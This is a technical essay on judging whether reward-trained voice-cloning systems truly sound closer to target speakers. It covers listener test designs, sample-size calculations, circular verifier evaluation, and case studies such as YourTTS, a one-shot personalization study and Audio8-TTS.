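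FlowTTS-GRPO rewards closeness to the reference recording, and the evaluation measures closeness to the same recording. If training taught CosyVoice 3 to copy more of each recording's mood and background, scores from both ERes2Net and WavLM would rise. The WavLM result can't rule this out, even if WavLM is fully independent of ERes2Net.

It would be more informative to score the clones against a different recording of the same speaker, which the Seed-TTS test set already contains for every sample. If the gain stayed about the same size, the system would have moved closer to the speaker's voice, but if most of it vanished, the system would mainly have become better at copying one recording. A recording from another day would be better still, since two clips from one session share background noise.

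#### What the listeners heard

Wang and colleagues' listeners preferred the trained versions of both F5-TTS and CosyVoice 3, overall and for similarity of timbre. People could therefore hear an improvement even though the gain on the held-out verifier was about half the gain on the rewarded one.

The listeners' preference is weaker evidence about the size of the gain. A paired comparison shows which version sounds closer but not by how much, and a listener may also favour a clone because it copies the mood of the reference recording. The CosyVoice 3 results therefore don't show that the full rise of 0.029 came from a closer voice, even though little of it seems specific to ERes2Net.

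## Checking a gain with human similarity ratings

Two verifiers can share an error, so their agreement can't establish that a voice sounds closer to the target. Only listeners can establish that, because the score is meant to measure how similar voices sound to people. But listeners disagree, and the result of a listening test depends on the wording of the question, the reference recording and the number of ratings.

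### Four ways to ask about likeness

In the most common design, listeners hear a generated clip and a reference recording and rate their similarity from 1 to 5. The mean of these ratings is the similarity MOS, or SMOS, which *TTSDS2* (2025) uses for voice cloning alongside separate ratings of naturalness. The scale's labels vary between studies. Cooper and colleagues used a scale from "definitely a different speaker" to "definitely the same speaker", so listeners rated how sure they were about identity. Li and colleagues' scale ran from completely different to identical, so listeners rated how alike the voices were. A clone that is recognisable but slightly off could score higher on the first scale than on the second.

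SMOS measures the size of a difference, but only within one test. When Li and colleagues ran two tests with the same scale, DMOSpeech averaged 4.49 in one and 4.35 in the other, and real recordings averaged 3.86 and 3.51. The clips and the competing systems differed between the tests. SMOS values from different papers therefore can't be compared.

In a second design, listeners hear several systems' versions of a sentence together and rate each from 0 to 100 for speaker similarity to the same reference. The design derives from MUSHRA, a test of audio quality. *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (Deja, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) analysed 730,308 such ratings, which 788 trained listeners gave to speech from 354 systems. Hearing the versions together makes small differences easier to notice, but each rating then depends partly on which other systems are in the set.

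Other researchers ask only whether two recordings come from the same person. In *Speaker Generation*, Stanton, Shannon and colleagues (2021) asked listeners this about 1,294 pairs of clips. Each pair got three answers, so it could score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the method therefore needs many answers to reveal fine differences. The result is easy to interpret, though, because it is the share of listeners who take the clone for the real person.

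In a paired preference test, listeners hear the reference and two versions of a sentence, then choose the version whose voice sounds closer to the reference. This suits a before-and-after check because listeners can still show a preference when they would rate both versions near the top of a five-point scale. However, the test only compares the two versions, so the preferred one may still be a poor clone.

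### Real recordings as controls

A rating of 4.1, or a "same" answer from 59% of listeners, means little unless the same listeners have also judged real recordings. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 same-or-different judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When a pair had two different speakers, they matched in gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

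| Recording compared with the reference | Listeners who answered "same" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Different recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| Clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| Real recording of a different speaker | 26% |
| Clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners judged the clones to be the same person as the original speaker 59% of the time, compared with 69% for real same-speaker pairs and 26% for different-speaker pairs. The clones therefore covered $(59-26)/(69-26)$, or about 77%, of the gap between the two controls.

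Li and colleagues' listeners rated clones above real speech for voice similarity, the opposite of Tang and Groh's result. Real recordings scored 3.51, DMOSpeech scored 4.35, and even the generator it came from, which had no verifier loss, scored 4.03. The choice of reference recording is a likely reason for the disagreement. Li and colleagues' listeners compared each clone with the prompt it was made from, whereas Tang and Groh made each clone from one recording and compared it with another.

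Listeners, like verifiers, can give a system higher similarity scores for copying a recording's mood and background. In both cases, the clone should be compared with a different recording of the speaker, and that recording should be long enough to judge. In *YourTTS*, Casanova, Weber and colleagues (2021) chose a 20-word sentence that all their VCTK test speakers had read, and for other datasets they drew recordings of at least five seconds.

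Controls can also catch people who answer at random. Li and colleagues hid mismatched speakers and identical clips among their trials, and discarded everyone who rated a mismatched pair above 3 or an identical pair below 4. They lost about 30% of responses with four checks and 40% with eight. Some excluded listeners may have been paying attention. For example, if attentive listeners failed each check 5% of the time, 19% of them would fail at least one of four checks and 34% would fail at least one of eight. The mismatched pairs should therefore sound obviously different, and the evaluator should set the exclusion rule before seeing any results.

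### Separating the voice from audio quality and accent

Listeners' similarity ratings can depend on audio quality as well as the voice. Cooper and colleagues played natural speech at 16 kHz and 24 kHz, and listeners rated the 24 kHz version significantly closer to the target speaker, even though the speaker was the same in both. Training that cleans up a system's output could raise SMOS in the same way.

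Clear instructions help. In *VoxSim*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024) told listeners to attend only to the voice and ignore the words, language and acoustic environment. Asking about other qualities separately also helps, because listeners who dislike the audio can say so there. Li and colleagues asked for separate ratings of naturalness, sound quality, voice and speaking style.

Accent is harder to separate, because it is partly a property of the speaker. Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026), in *CodecMOS-Accent*, asked listeners whether two clips had the same speaker and, separately, whether they had the same accent "regardless of whether they sound like the same person". The two ratings still correlated at 0.75 across clips and 0.97 across systems. Systems that copy a voice well may also copy its accent well, or listeners may use accent to decide who is speaking. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker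 Similarity* (2026) has listeners mark the parts of words where they hear an accent difference, which shows what led to a low accent rating.

The listener's accent also affects similarity ratings. In Huang and colleagues' data, listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave an average speaker-similarity rating of 4.12, compared with 4.00 from other listeners. This difference is as large as many of the gains that listening tests are used to detect. If different groups of listeners rate the old and new versions of a system, a difference in the groups' mix of accents could by itself produce an apparent gain.

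### Why naturalness is not enough

Several of the systems trained with a similarity reward have human ratings of naturalness or overall preference, but not of similarity. A cloned voice can sound entirely human without sounding like the target speaker. Naturalness and speaker similarity correlated at 0.66 across Huang and colleagues' systems, but at only 0.31 across individual clips. NeuTTS Air scored 4.06 for naturalness and 3.27 for similarity. MaskGCT scored lower for naturalness, at 3.76, but much higher for similarity, at 4.59.

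Training can raise a voice's similarity rating while lowering its naturalness rating. Casanova and colleagues fine-tuned YourTTS on 20 seconds of speech from a Portuguese woman whose voice it had copied badly. Similarity rose from 2.77 to 4.43, and naturalness fell from 3.59 to 3.48. Judged on naturalness alone, the fine-tuning would have seemed slightly harmful.

### How many ratings a test needs

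Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a rise of 0.1 points in SMOS. To have an 80% chance of finding it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, when different listeners rate each version, the number of ratings needed per version is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $n$ is about 1,570 per version, or 3,140 in total. A standard deviation of 1 is realistic. Huang and colleagues' confidence intervals, with about 784 ratings per system, imply values between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 for the cloning systems.

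Pairing cuts the number a good deal. If each listener rates both versions of the same sentence against the same reference, the listener's general strictness cancels out of the difference. The formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If that is 0.8, the test needs about 500 pairs, or 1,000 ratings.

Preference votes don't record the size of each difference. If votes followed the sign of these rating differences, and the differences were normally distributed, a rise of 0.1 would correspond to a 55% preference for the new version, and detecting it would take about 780 votes. People may hear small differences better in a direct comparison, which would lower the number. For example, detecting a 60% preference takes about 190 votes. Same-or-different judgements are the least efficient here. An evaluator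 would need roughly 4,200 judgements per version to detect a rise in "same" answers from 59% to 62%, which is about 7% of the distance between Tang and Groh's two controls.

All these figures are for independent ratings, but ratings by one person tend to be similar. If each listener rates $m$ pairs, and the rating differences from one listener have correlation $r$, the required number of pairs is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)r$. With 20 pairs per listener and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the test requires about 980 pairs from 49 listeners.

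A test with too few target speakers can miss a real gain no matter how many ratings it collects. Suppose the true gain averages 0.1 but varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 0.15. With ten speakers, the standard error of the average gain can't fall below $0.15/\sqrt{10} = 0.047$, so the chance of detecting the gain is only about 56% even with unlimited ratings. Raising that chance to 80% would take at least 18 speakers.

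A nonsignificant difference in a small test is weak evidence that there was no gain. The confidence interval of the difference is more useful than the result of the significance test. An estimate of 0.02 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05 rules out a gain of 0.1, but the same estimate with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14 doesn't.

### The YourTTS result

YourTTS shows how easily such results can be misread. Casanova and colleagues trained versions on one, two and three languages, then trained each for another 50,000 steps with a speaker-consistency loss. The loss used the verifier H/ASP, which also supplied the input embeddings. They computed the reported similarity score with a different verifier, Resemblyzer, so the evaluation was not circular. The arrows in the table point from the version before the extra training to the version after it.

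| Test speakers | Languages in training | SIM (Resemblyzer) | Similarity rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK | 1 | 0.864 → 0.861 | 4.16 → 4.13 | 4.21 → 4.20 |
| VCTK | 2 | 0.857 → 0.864 | 4.15 → 4.17 | 4.24 → 4.19 |
| VCTK | 3 | 0.851 → 0.855 | 4.10 → 4.06 | 4.21 → 4.22 |
| LibriTTS | 1 | 0.754 → 0.765 | 3.98 → 4.05 | 4.25 → 4.21 |
| LibriTTS | 2 | 0.762 → 0.773 | 4.01 → 4.01 | 4.22 → 4.23 |
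| LibriTTS | 3 | 0.761 → 0.778 | 4.01 → 3.98 | 4.21 → 4.17 |
| Portuguese | 2 | 0.740 → 0.745 | 3.02 → 2.98 | 3.96 → 4.09 |
| Portuguese | 3 | 0.761 → 0.766 | 3.19 → 3.17 | 4.01 → 4.11 |

SIM rose in seven of the eight comparisons, and the average change across all eight was +0.007. Human similarity ratings rose in two, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Casanova and colleagues called the ratings inconclusive because the confidence intervals overlapped, which seems right. The English intervals were between ±0.05 and ±0.07, and if the ratings were independent, a test with that precision would fail to detect a true gain of 0.1 more than a third of the time.

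They also thought the loss had slightly lowered audio quality, perhaps by teaching the system to reproduce noise and distortion from the reference recording. The evidence for this is weak, since quality fell by an average of 0.02 in English and rose by 0.13 and 0.10 in Portuguese.

The program computed the loss but never used it to change the generator, because the verifier's code ran under an instruction that switches off gradient calculation. Casanova (2023) removed the instruction in February 2023 in *Fix Speaker Consistency Loss (SCL)*. The table therefore compares each system with a copy of itself that had trained for longer.

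The rise in SIM can't have come from the generator exploiting H/ASP, and the ratings don't measure whether a working speaker-consistency loss helps listeners. Li and colleagues cite YourTTS as an earlier attempt in which the loss brought little improvement, and they blame parts of its design that blocked gradients. The coding error is a simpler explanation. A control version trained for another 50,000 steps without the loss, like the matched baseline Cai and colleagues used, would have shown that the rise in SIM did not depend on the loss.

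### How well SIM tracks listeners

Developers often justify the use of SIM by its correlation with listeners' ratings. The published correlations vary widely, mainly because they measure different things.

| Study | What was compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Averages for systems and speaker groups | 0.89 |
| Huang and colleagues | Averages for systems | 0.86 |
| Huang and colleagues | Individual clips | 0.39 |
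| Li and colleagues | Individual clips | 0.55 |
| Deja and colleagues | Individual clips, best of three verifiers | 0.63 |
| Ahn and colleagues | Pairs of real recordings, ECAPA-TDNN | 0.77 |
| Ahn and colleagues | Real and converted speech, ECAPA-TDNN | 0.51 |

Averaging over a system's clips removes much of the large disagreement between listeners. When Deja and colleagues split their listeners at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings of the same clips correlated at only 0.84, although at least 20 people had rated each clip. In Tang and Groh's data, the share of "same" answers for clones had a reliability of 0.58, with about ten judgements per pair. Even a perfect measure of likeness would correlate with those answers at only $\sqrt{0.58}$, or 0.76. By the standard formula for adding judges, 40 judgements per pair would raise the reliability to about 0.85, close to what Tang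 and Groh found for real pairs with that many judgements. Low correlations for individual clips are therefore partly due to too few ratings.

Even after Tang and Groh allowed for noise, the best of the eleven models they tested explained only 61% of the variation that a perfect model could have explained. Resemblyzer had an equal error rate of 12% on their speaker labels, but it matched listeners about as well as verifiers with rates below 2%.

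Large differences between systems also raise the correlation between averages, as they probably did for Cooper and colleagues. In the published averages for *CodecMOS-Accent*, the correlation is 0.88 across all 15 cloning systems but 0.72 across the nine that listeners rated above 4. Within that group, VoiceStar has a lower SIM than CosyVoice 2 (0.597 versus 0.724) but a higher rating (4.40 versus 4.24). Huang and colleagues' figure of 0.86 therefore gives much less support for ranking two good systems by SIM than for telling good systems from bad ones.

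VoxSim contains 69,409 similarity ratings, on a six-point scale, of 41,578 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1. Some pairs have one speaker and others have two. Chen and colleagues found that scoring same-speaker pairs 1 and all others 0 gives a rank correlation of 0.715 with these ratings. ECAPA-TDNN's rank correlation on the VoxSim test set is not much higher, at 0.758. Most of its agreement with listeners could therefore come from recognising which pairs share a speaker. In an evaluation of clones, every pair is meant to share a speaker, so recognising this doesn't help to compare them.

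### A correlation can fail after optimisation

Even a high correlation between SIM and ratings, measured with many listeners, applies only to the clips used to measure it. Suppose training adds 0.04 to the SIM of every clip a system produces and leaves the voices unchanged. The correlation across the new clips is the same as before, because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation, even though the whole gain of 0.04 is error.

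Training can also change the voice in ways that SIM misses. The original generator behind DMOSpeech had a SIM of 0.55 and a voice-similarity rating of 4.03. A four-step version trained with the text loss had the same SIM but a rating of 3.73. Li and colleagues suggest that the faster version drifted towards a more generic voice while keeping the broad features that the verifier measures. This version was trained without the verifier loss, so the relation between SIM and ratings can change even when a system has not learned to exploit the score.

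The reported correlation of 0.55 between SIM and human ratings pools clips from all the experiments, including systems trained with the verifier loss. That loss greatly raised both SIM and ratings, which increases the pooled correlation. The correlation doesn't show that a further 0.02 gain in SIM from the same loss would be audible.

One remedy is to plot human similarity ratings against SIM for systems not tuned with a verifier, then check whether the tuned system falls below the trend. This requires more systems than most papers include. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DiTTo-TTS and VoiceCraft had nearly equal SIMs (0.62 and 0.61) but ratings of 4.16 and 3.41. With this much scatter, only a very large inflation of SIM would be noticeable.

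### Models that predict similarity ratings

Verifiers' scores agree only loosely with listeners' ratings, so some researchers train models on the ratings themselves. Ahn and colleagues adjusted verifiers so that the cosine between two embeddings matched the listeners' rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. On speakers outside the training set, this raised ECAPA-TDNN's correlation with listeners' ratings from 0.768 to 0.829 and that of a WavLM-based verifier from 0.752 to 0.835.

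Deja and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and trained a small network to predict the 0–100 rating from them. Their loss for one clip is

$$L = \frac{|\bar{x} - \hat{x}|}{\sigma_x}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the listeners' mean rating, $\hat{x}$ is the prediction and $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the individual ratings. An error of 10 points costs 2 when listeners largely agree, with a spread of 5, and only 0.5 when the spread is 20. The best version reached a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.63 for the best raw embedding distance and 0.84 between the two halves of the listeners. The data covered only 13 target speakers, however, and the average over separate test sets was 0.71.

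These models reproduce the habits of the people who supplied the ratings. Ahn and colleagues' twelve listeners (Chen and colleagues count 13) together gave each pair fewer than two ratings on average. They were also told to use the six points of the scale about equally often, so a rating of 4 depends on the mix of pairs in VoxSim as well as on how alike the two voices are. Ahn and colleagues removed pairs on which listeners differed by more than three points, which makes the listeners look more consistent than they were.

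Performance also drops on generated speech. The WavLM-based predictor, trained only on VoxSim's real recordings, had a correlation of 0.566 with ratings of voice-converted speech from a 2018 competition. Further training on data from that competition raised the correlation only to 0.609.

A predictor of ratings can serve as another check on a gain if it played no part in building the system. A predictor used as a reward or a selection rule becomes a training verifier like any other. In the best-of-$N$ model, the real share of a gain is the square of the correlation between score and likeness. A correlation of 0.83 would make that share 69%, and one of 0.57 would make it 32%. The true correlations are probably higher than these because the ratings are noisy, but candidates from one good system differ less than the recordings in VoxSim do, which lowers the correlation. Many predictors also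 start from ECAPA-TDNN or WavLM, so they may share errors with the verifiers they are meant to check.

Listening tests can overstate a checkpoint's quality when they are also used to select it. Suppose a team has listeners rate eight equally good checkpoints, where each average rating has a standard error of 0.04, and keeps the one rated highest. On average, that checkpoint's rating will be $1.42 \times 0.04$, or about 0.06 points, too high. The team can remove this bias by having new listeners rate the chosen checkpoint on new sentences, alongside the version it replaces.

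## Judging a reported gain

A thorough evaluation of a change to a cloning system measures the gain in the training verifier's score, the gain in the held-out verifiers' scores, and the change in listeners' similarity judgments. These results often disagree, and how they disagree helps identify the cause.

An evaluator must first decide whether each result is a rise, a fall or no change. This is easier if the evaluator sets the smallest gain that matters, $m$, before seeing the results. It might be 0.1 points of SMOS, or 3% of the range between the real-speech anchors. A result counts as no change if its whole confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. It counts as a rise if the interval lies above zero and extends above $m$, and as a fall if the interval lies below zero and extends below $-m$. Any other result is undecided until the evaluator collects more data.

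### Reading the three results together

The table covers the patterns an evaluator is most likely to meet. "Listeners" means listeners who judged similarity to the target speaker.

| Training verifier | Held-out verifiers | Listeners | What it supports | What else could explain it | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Rise | A closer voice | Closer copying of the reference recording's mood or noise | Compare the clones with a different recording of the speaker |
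| Rise | Rise | No change | An error that the verifiers share, or a gain too small to hear | Ratings already near the top of the scale | Paired preference test on similarity |
| Rise | Rise | Fall | A shared error that grew at the expense of likeness | Worse audio or a wrong accent lowered the ratings | Ask about quality and accent separately, and measure rhythm |
| Rise | No change | Rise | A real gain that the training verifier exaggerates | Listeners rewarded cleaner audio | Match noise and frequency balance, then add another held-out verifier |
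| Rise | No change | No change | Errors peculiar to the training verifier | A small real gain that only the training verifier detects | Paired preference test, and a held-out verifier with a different training history |
| Rise | Fall | No change or fall | Training that went too far | A change in the audio that lowers the held-out scores | Match the audio and rescore, then test earlier checkpoints |
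| Rise | Not measured | Not measured | Only that training raised its own target | Any of the explanations above | Rescore the same clips with held-out verifiers |
| No change | No change | No change | A reward with little effect | Other rewards outweighed it | Train on similarity alone |
| No change | No change | Rise | An improvement that verifiers miss, such as rhythm | Listeners judged overall quality instead of similarity | Check the question, and measure rhythm |
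| Fall | Fall | Rise | A closer voice in audio that differs more from the reference | Listeners preferred cleaner audio | Match noise and frequency balance, then rescore |

Listeners' judgments count most in this table. *RRPO* (2025), which trains speech models to express emotion using a learned reward, also relies mainly on listeners to check whether training had gamed that reward. Its listening test used 50 utterances and 20 native Mandarin listeners.

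FlowTTS-GRPO belongs in the top row, though the comparison with a different recording of each speaker would still be worth running.

When both kinds of verifier show a rise but listeners report no change, the gain may be inaudible, or the listening test may have missed it. Yang and colleagues argue in their position paper on evaluating text-to-speech that further gains in SIM bring little audible benefit above a certain threshold. They also note that ratings of good systems bunch together near the top of a five-point scale. A paired preference test can separate the two explanations. If listeners who compare the versions directly choose each about half the time, with a narrow interval, the gain is probably inaudible. A clear preference would mean that the rating scale had hidden it.

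The case in the bottom row looks odd but can easily occur. Carbonneau and colleagues mention that several entries in the 2023 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition, sounded better than the recordings used to train them. SIM can fall when a clean clip is scored against a noisy reference, even if the voice stays the same or improves.

If the held-out verifiers disagree with one another, the lowest gain on the common scale should decide the row.

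Two reports from October 2026 show how to apply the table when some of the results are missing.

### One-shot personalization

In *Beyond Fixed Targets*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a separate copy of the speech model LLaSA-1B to each speaker, training it on one short recording and its transcript. They tested the copies on the English part of the Seed-TTS test set.

The obvious method, training the model further on that one recording, failed badly. The model learned to stop as soon as the recording ended, so when the same recording was later used as the prompt, the output was often blank or nearly blank.

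Park and colleagues therefore tried two methods that learn from speech the model has just generated. One is GRPO with a speaker-similarity reward, which samples eight candidates for each text. The other is on-policy self-distillation, which uses no verifier. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the teacher and receives the text together with the reference recording and its transcript. The student receives only the text. The student generates a sequence of audio tokens $y$, and training then minimises

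$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, c, r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $r$ is the reference recording and $c$ is its transcript. The student's probabilities for the next audio token are $\pi_\theta$, and the teacher's are $\pi_{\theta_0}$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. The student thus learns to produce the voice without the recording as input, but in the test it also receives the recording.

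| Method | Verifier in training | SIM | Word error rate | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | 0.574 | 3.7% | 3.83 ± 0.16 |
| Training on the one recording | No | 0.536 | 18.2% | 3.42 ± 0.21 |
| Training on the model's own clones | No | 0.586 | 8.3% | Not reported |
| Self-distillation with extra texts | No | 0.609 | 3.7% | 3.80 ± 0.15 |
| GRPO with a similarity reward | Yes | 0.647 | 3.0% | 3.87 ± 0.15 |

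GRPO raised SIM by 0.073, the largest gain in the study. Park and colleagues computed the reported scores with ECAPA-TDNN. They also call the reward SIM and define it as the cosine similarity between speaker embeddings, but they don't say which verifier they used for it. The shared name suggests that they used ECAPA-TDNN for both, which would make the evaluation circular. GRPO's result therefore belongs in the row for a rise under the training verifier with nothing else measured.

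The smaller gain from self-distillation is better supported. No verifier influenced that training, so ECAPA-TDNN is a held-out verifier for this method, and the similarity it measured rose by 0.035. A gain of that size was therefore possible without the reward. GRPO gained a further 0.038, which has not been independently checked. Self-distillation reached 0.613 in another run that drew fresh samples for every update, so the unchecked part of GRPO's gain may be nearer 0.034.

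Self-distillation shows what the model could do without a verifier, but it doesn't show how much of GRPO's gain is real. The whole gain, including the last 0.038, could be real, because GRPO receives a more direct signal about the voice than self-distillation does. But GRPO may have reached 0.609 in a different way from self-distillation, so some of its first 0.035 could come from the verifier's errors.

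Fewer failed clips can't explain much of the difference. Training on the one recording raised the word error rate by 14.5 percentage points, largely through blank output, and lowered SIM by 0.038. GRPO's word error rate was only 0.7 points below self-distillation's, which should raise SIM by a few thousandths at most.

The naturalness ratings aren't evidence about similarity either. They come from 120 evaluations by 93 people, and GRPO's average differs from the unadapted model's by 0.04, well within the intervals. This suggests that the reward didn't greatly harm naturalness.

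Training a separate model for each speaker increases the risk of inflation, because the weights no longer have to work for every voice. Each copy of the model had one target embedding, and GRPO could reinforce any sound that moved the output towards it, including hiss or room echo from the target recording. The training objective penalised moving away from the original model, which limits such changes but doesn't rule them out.

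#### Using self-distillation as a yardstick

The self-distillation clips are a useful control because they show how much a held-out score should rise when training involves no verifier. Self-distillation raised the ECAPA-TDNN score by 0.035. Suppose it raises the score from a new verifier B by 0.030. At the same ratio, GRPO's ECAPA-TDNN gain of 0.073 should come with a gain of about 0.063 under B.

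If B instead rises by only 0.035 for GRPO, moving from self-distillation to GRPO adds 0.005 under B, not the expected 0.033. Most of the extra 0.038 would then be specific to ECAPA-TDNN. If B rises by about 0.063, GRPO's advantage is probably not specific to one verifier, though it could still come from copying the prompt more closely.

Scoring each clone against the test set's second real recording of the same speaker would check for such copying. Park and colleagues included real recordings in the naturalness test, where the recordings averaged 4.38, but reported no SIM for them. The study therefore also lacks a score between two real recordings of the same speaker to compare with the clones' scores. If GRPO still scores higher than self-distillation against the second recording, listeners should hear paired clips from the two methods and judge which sounds closer to the speaker in that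 recording.

### Audio8-TTS

In the personalization study, the reward came with a large rise in SIM, but Audio8-TTS, a 0.6-billion-parameter cloning system, shows that this does not always happen. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained the system with supervised learning on recorded speech, then with GRPO on rewards for word accuracy and similarity, and finally with GRPO on the same rewards with a realism reward added.

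| | Supervised training | Word and similarity rewards | Realism reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM, nine main languages | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| SIM, 13 other languages | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.679 |
| Error rate, nine main languages | 5.41% | 5.01% | 4.86% |
| Error rate, 13 other languages | 22.36% | 22.53% | 20.77% |

The similarity reward came from a WavLM-based verifier, and according to the note to the published results, the same speaker encoder was used throughout. The scores are therefore comparable across stages, but the evaluation is probably circular. Yet the stage that introduced the reward raised SIM by only 0.004 in the main languages and lowered it by 0.001 in the others. The 0.004 gain is tiny, though it may exceed sampling noise because the main test has 500 items per language.

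#### Why the similarity reward did so little

The combined reward in that stage was

$$s = 0.7\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WER}}{2}\right) + 0.3\,\frac{\mathrm{SIM}}{0.85}$$

with each term limited to the range from 0 to its weight. Under this formula, raising SIM by 0.01 is worth about the same as lowering the word error rate by one percentage point. For a ten-word sentence, one wrong word costs as much as a drop of about 0.10 in SIM. Candidates for the same prompt probably seldom differ that much in similarity, so whenever some of them misread a word, accuracy largely decided which ones training favoured.

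That can't be the whole explanation. When all the candidates read the text correctly, only SIM separates them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives even small differences their full effect. The model may have produced few candidates with a closer voice. Cai, Lin and colleagues similarly say of prosody that this kind of training can make existing patterns more common but can't teach patterns the model never produces.

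Other systems show that one reward can interfere with another. Wang and colleagues found that similarity rewards varied less within a batch than predicted audio quality did, so similarity rose more slowly until they rescaled the rewards to have equal spread. In *FlexiVoice*, a similarity reward that competed with an emotion reward left results largely unchanged or worse.

A ceiling on SIM is a less likely cause. The finished Audio8-TTS scores 0.663 on the English part of the Seed-TTS test set, where real speech scores 0.734 with the usual WavLM-based verifier. Cai, Lin and colleagues don't give their exact checkpoint, so the comparison is rough, but the system appears to have had room to improve.

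#### What raised SIM in the final stage

The realism reward comes from a critic, a network trained to score how close a generated clip is to a human recording of the same sentence in the same voice. To train it, the developers had listeners rank the output of six speech systems and placed the human recordings above all six. They trained the critic on four systems, and its scores for the other two also matched the listeners' ranking. They also trained it to lower its score each time they shortened the pauses in a generated clip further.

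SIM rose by 0.018 in the main languages during this stage and by 0.042 in the others. This may not be an independent gain, even though the new reward was about realism, because the similarity reward was still active as part of a score with the same nominal weight as the critic's. The critic also takes its features from WavLM-large, so it may share errors with the WavLM-based verifier. It rewards closeness to a real recording of the target speaker, so it may also act as a second similarity reward.

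The final stage used prompts only in Chinese and English, but SIM still rose in all 13 other languages. This doesn't settle whether the generated voices became closer to the speakers' real voices, because a change in noise or frequency balance that raises the verifier's scores in any language would have the same effect.

Two further training runs would help explain the gain. One would continue with the word and similarity rewards, on the same prompts and for as many updates as the final stage, to show how much SIM rises with more training alone. The other would use the critic and the word reward but not the similarity reward. If SIM still rose by about 0.018 in that run, the similarity reward wasn't needed for the gain. A verifier with no WavLM base should score the clips from every run.

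#### What the listeners judged

Cai, Lin and colleagues also ran a blind listening study of all three stages. Listeners rated the first two about equally and strongly preferred the final one. SIM followed the same pattern, and the paper's abstract says the final stage improved "perceived prosodic naturalness and speaker similarity", so a reader could easily conclude that listeners heard a closer match to the speaker's voice.

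The study's description omits the question listeners were asked, so we can't conclude that they judged similarity. The paper is about realism, which suggests that they chose the clip that sounded better or more natural. Until the developers publish the question, the result is best read as an overall preference, which is weak evidence of whether the voice moved closer to its target.

The size of the preference is also unknown. The study reports Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses in paired comparisons into points. On the usual scale, a version that leads by $D$ points should win a share of

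$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

of its comparisons, which is 57% for a lead of 50 points and 76% for a lead of 200. The paper calls the final stage's rating "substantially higher" but gives neither the lead nor the number of votes. Nor does "similar" for the first two stages show that they were equally good.

Going by the table, the similarity reward had little effect in the stage that introduced it. The similarity score rose in the final stage, but the verifier that produced it was still part of the reward, and there was no held-out score or similarity judgment. The realism reward may well have produced a better system, and the listeners' preference is evidence that it did, but it is still unclear whether it also produced closer clones.

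### What a report should state

Speech synthesis papers often omit details of their listening tests. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023) surveyed 80 such papers from a 2022 conference. Fifty-one omitted the instructions given to listeners, and the same number didn't state how many people rated each clip.

In their own experiment, changing the wording of the instructions changed how the systems ranked. Listeners rated the same clips from three speech systems under four sets of instructions, which produced three different rankings. When asked about distortion, listeners gave VITS 3.98 and Tacotron 2 3.20. When asked about naturalness, they gave VITS 3.14 and Tacotron 2 3.23.

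Similarity questions can vary just as much. The instructions for *VoiceStar* include the recording condition in similarity, while VoxSim's exclude it. Hiss copied from the reference recording could therefore raise a *VoiceStar* rating but not a VoxSim one.

A report of a similarity gain should therefore state:

- **Verifiers:** the name and exact checkpoint of every verifier, and whether it served as an input, filter, loss, reward, selection rule or final score.
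- **Gains:** the change under each verifier, with a confidence interval, on the same prompts before and after.
- **Anchors:** each verifier's scores for real same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, and whether the clones were scored against their own prompts or other recordings.
- **Listeners:** the exact similarity question, the reference recording they heard, and the numbers of listeners, target speakers and ratings.

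## Training against a verifier while limiting inflation

A developer can use a verifier in training and limit how much of the gain comes from the verifier's errors. Each measure below limits only some kinds of error: those specific to one verifier, those shared by many verifiers, or the larger errors that unusual audio can cause. Few speech experiments have compared held-out scores with and without such a measure, so much of the case for these measures rests on reasoning.

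### Pass-or-fail rewards

When SIM is the reward, every increase in SIM raises the reward, however close the clone already is. A pass-or-fail reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the two recordings as the same speaker and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose four candidates have SIM scores of 0.70, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.80, and the verifier accepts anything above 0.60. With SIM as the reward, GRPO gives them advantages from −1.4 to 1.4. With a pass-or-fail reward, all four get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so training does not favor the clip at 0.80. In a group of eight where one candidate fails, the failed candidate gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the others gets about 0.4.

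In principle, a thresholded reward removes the incentive to exploit any verifier error, including errors that all verifiers share, once a clip is safely above the threshold. An error can still let a poor clone pass. The reward also provides no feedback once every candidate passes, so it is better for maintaining speaker similarity than for improving it.

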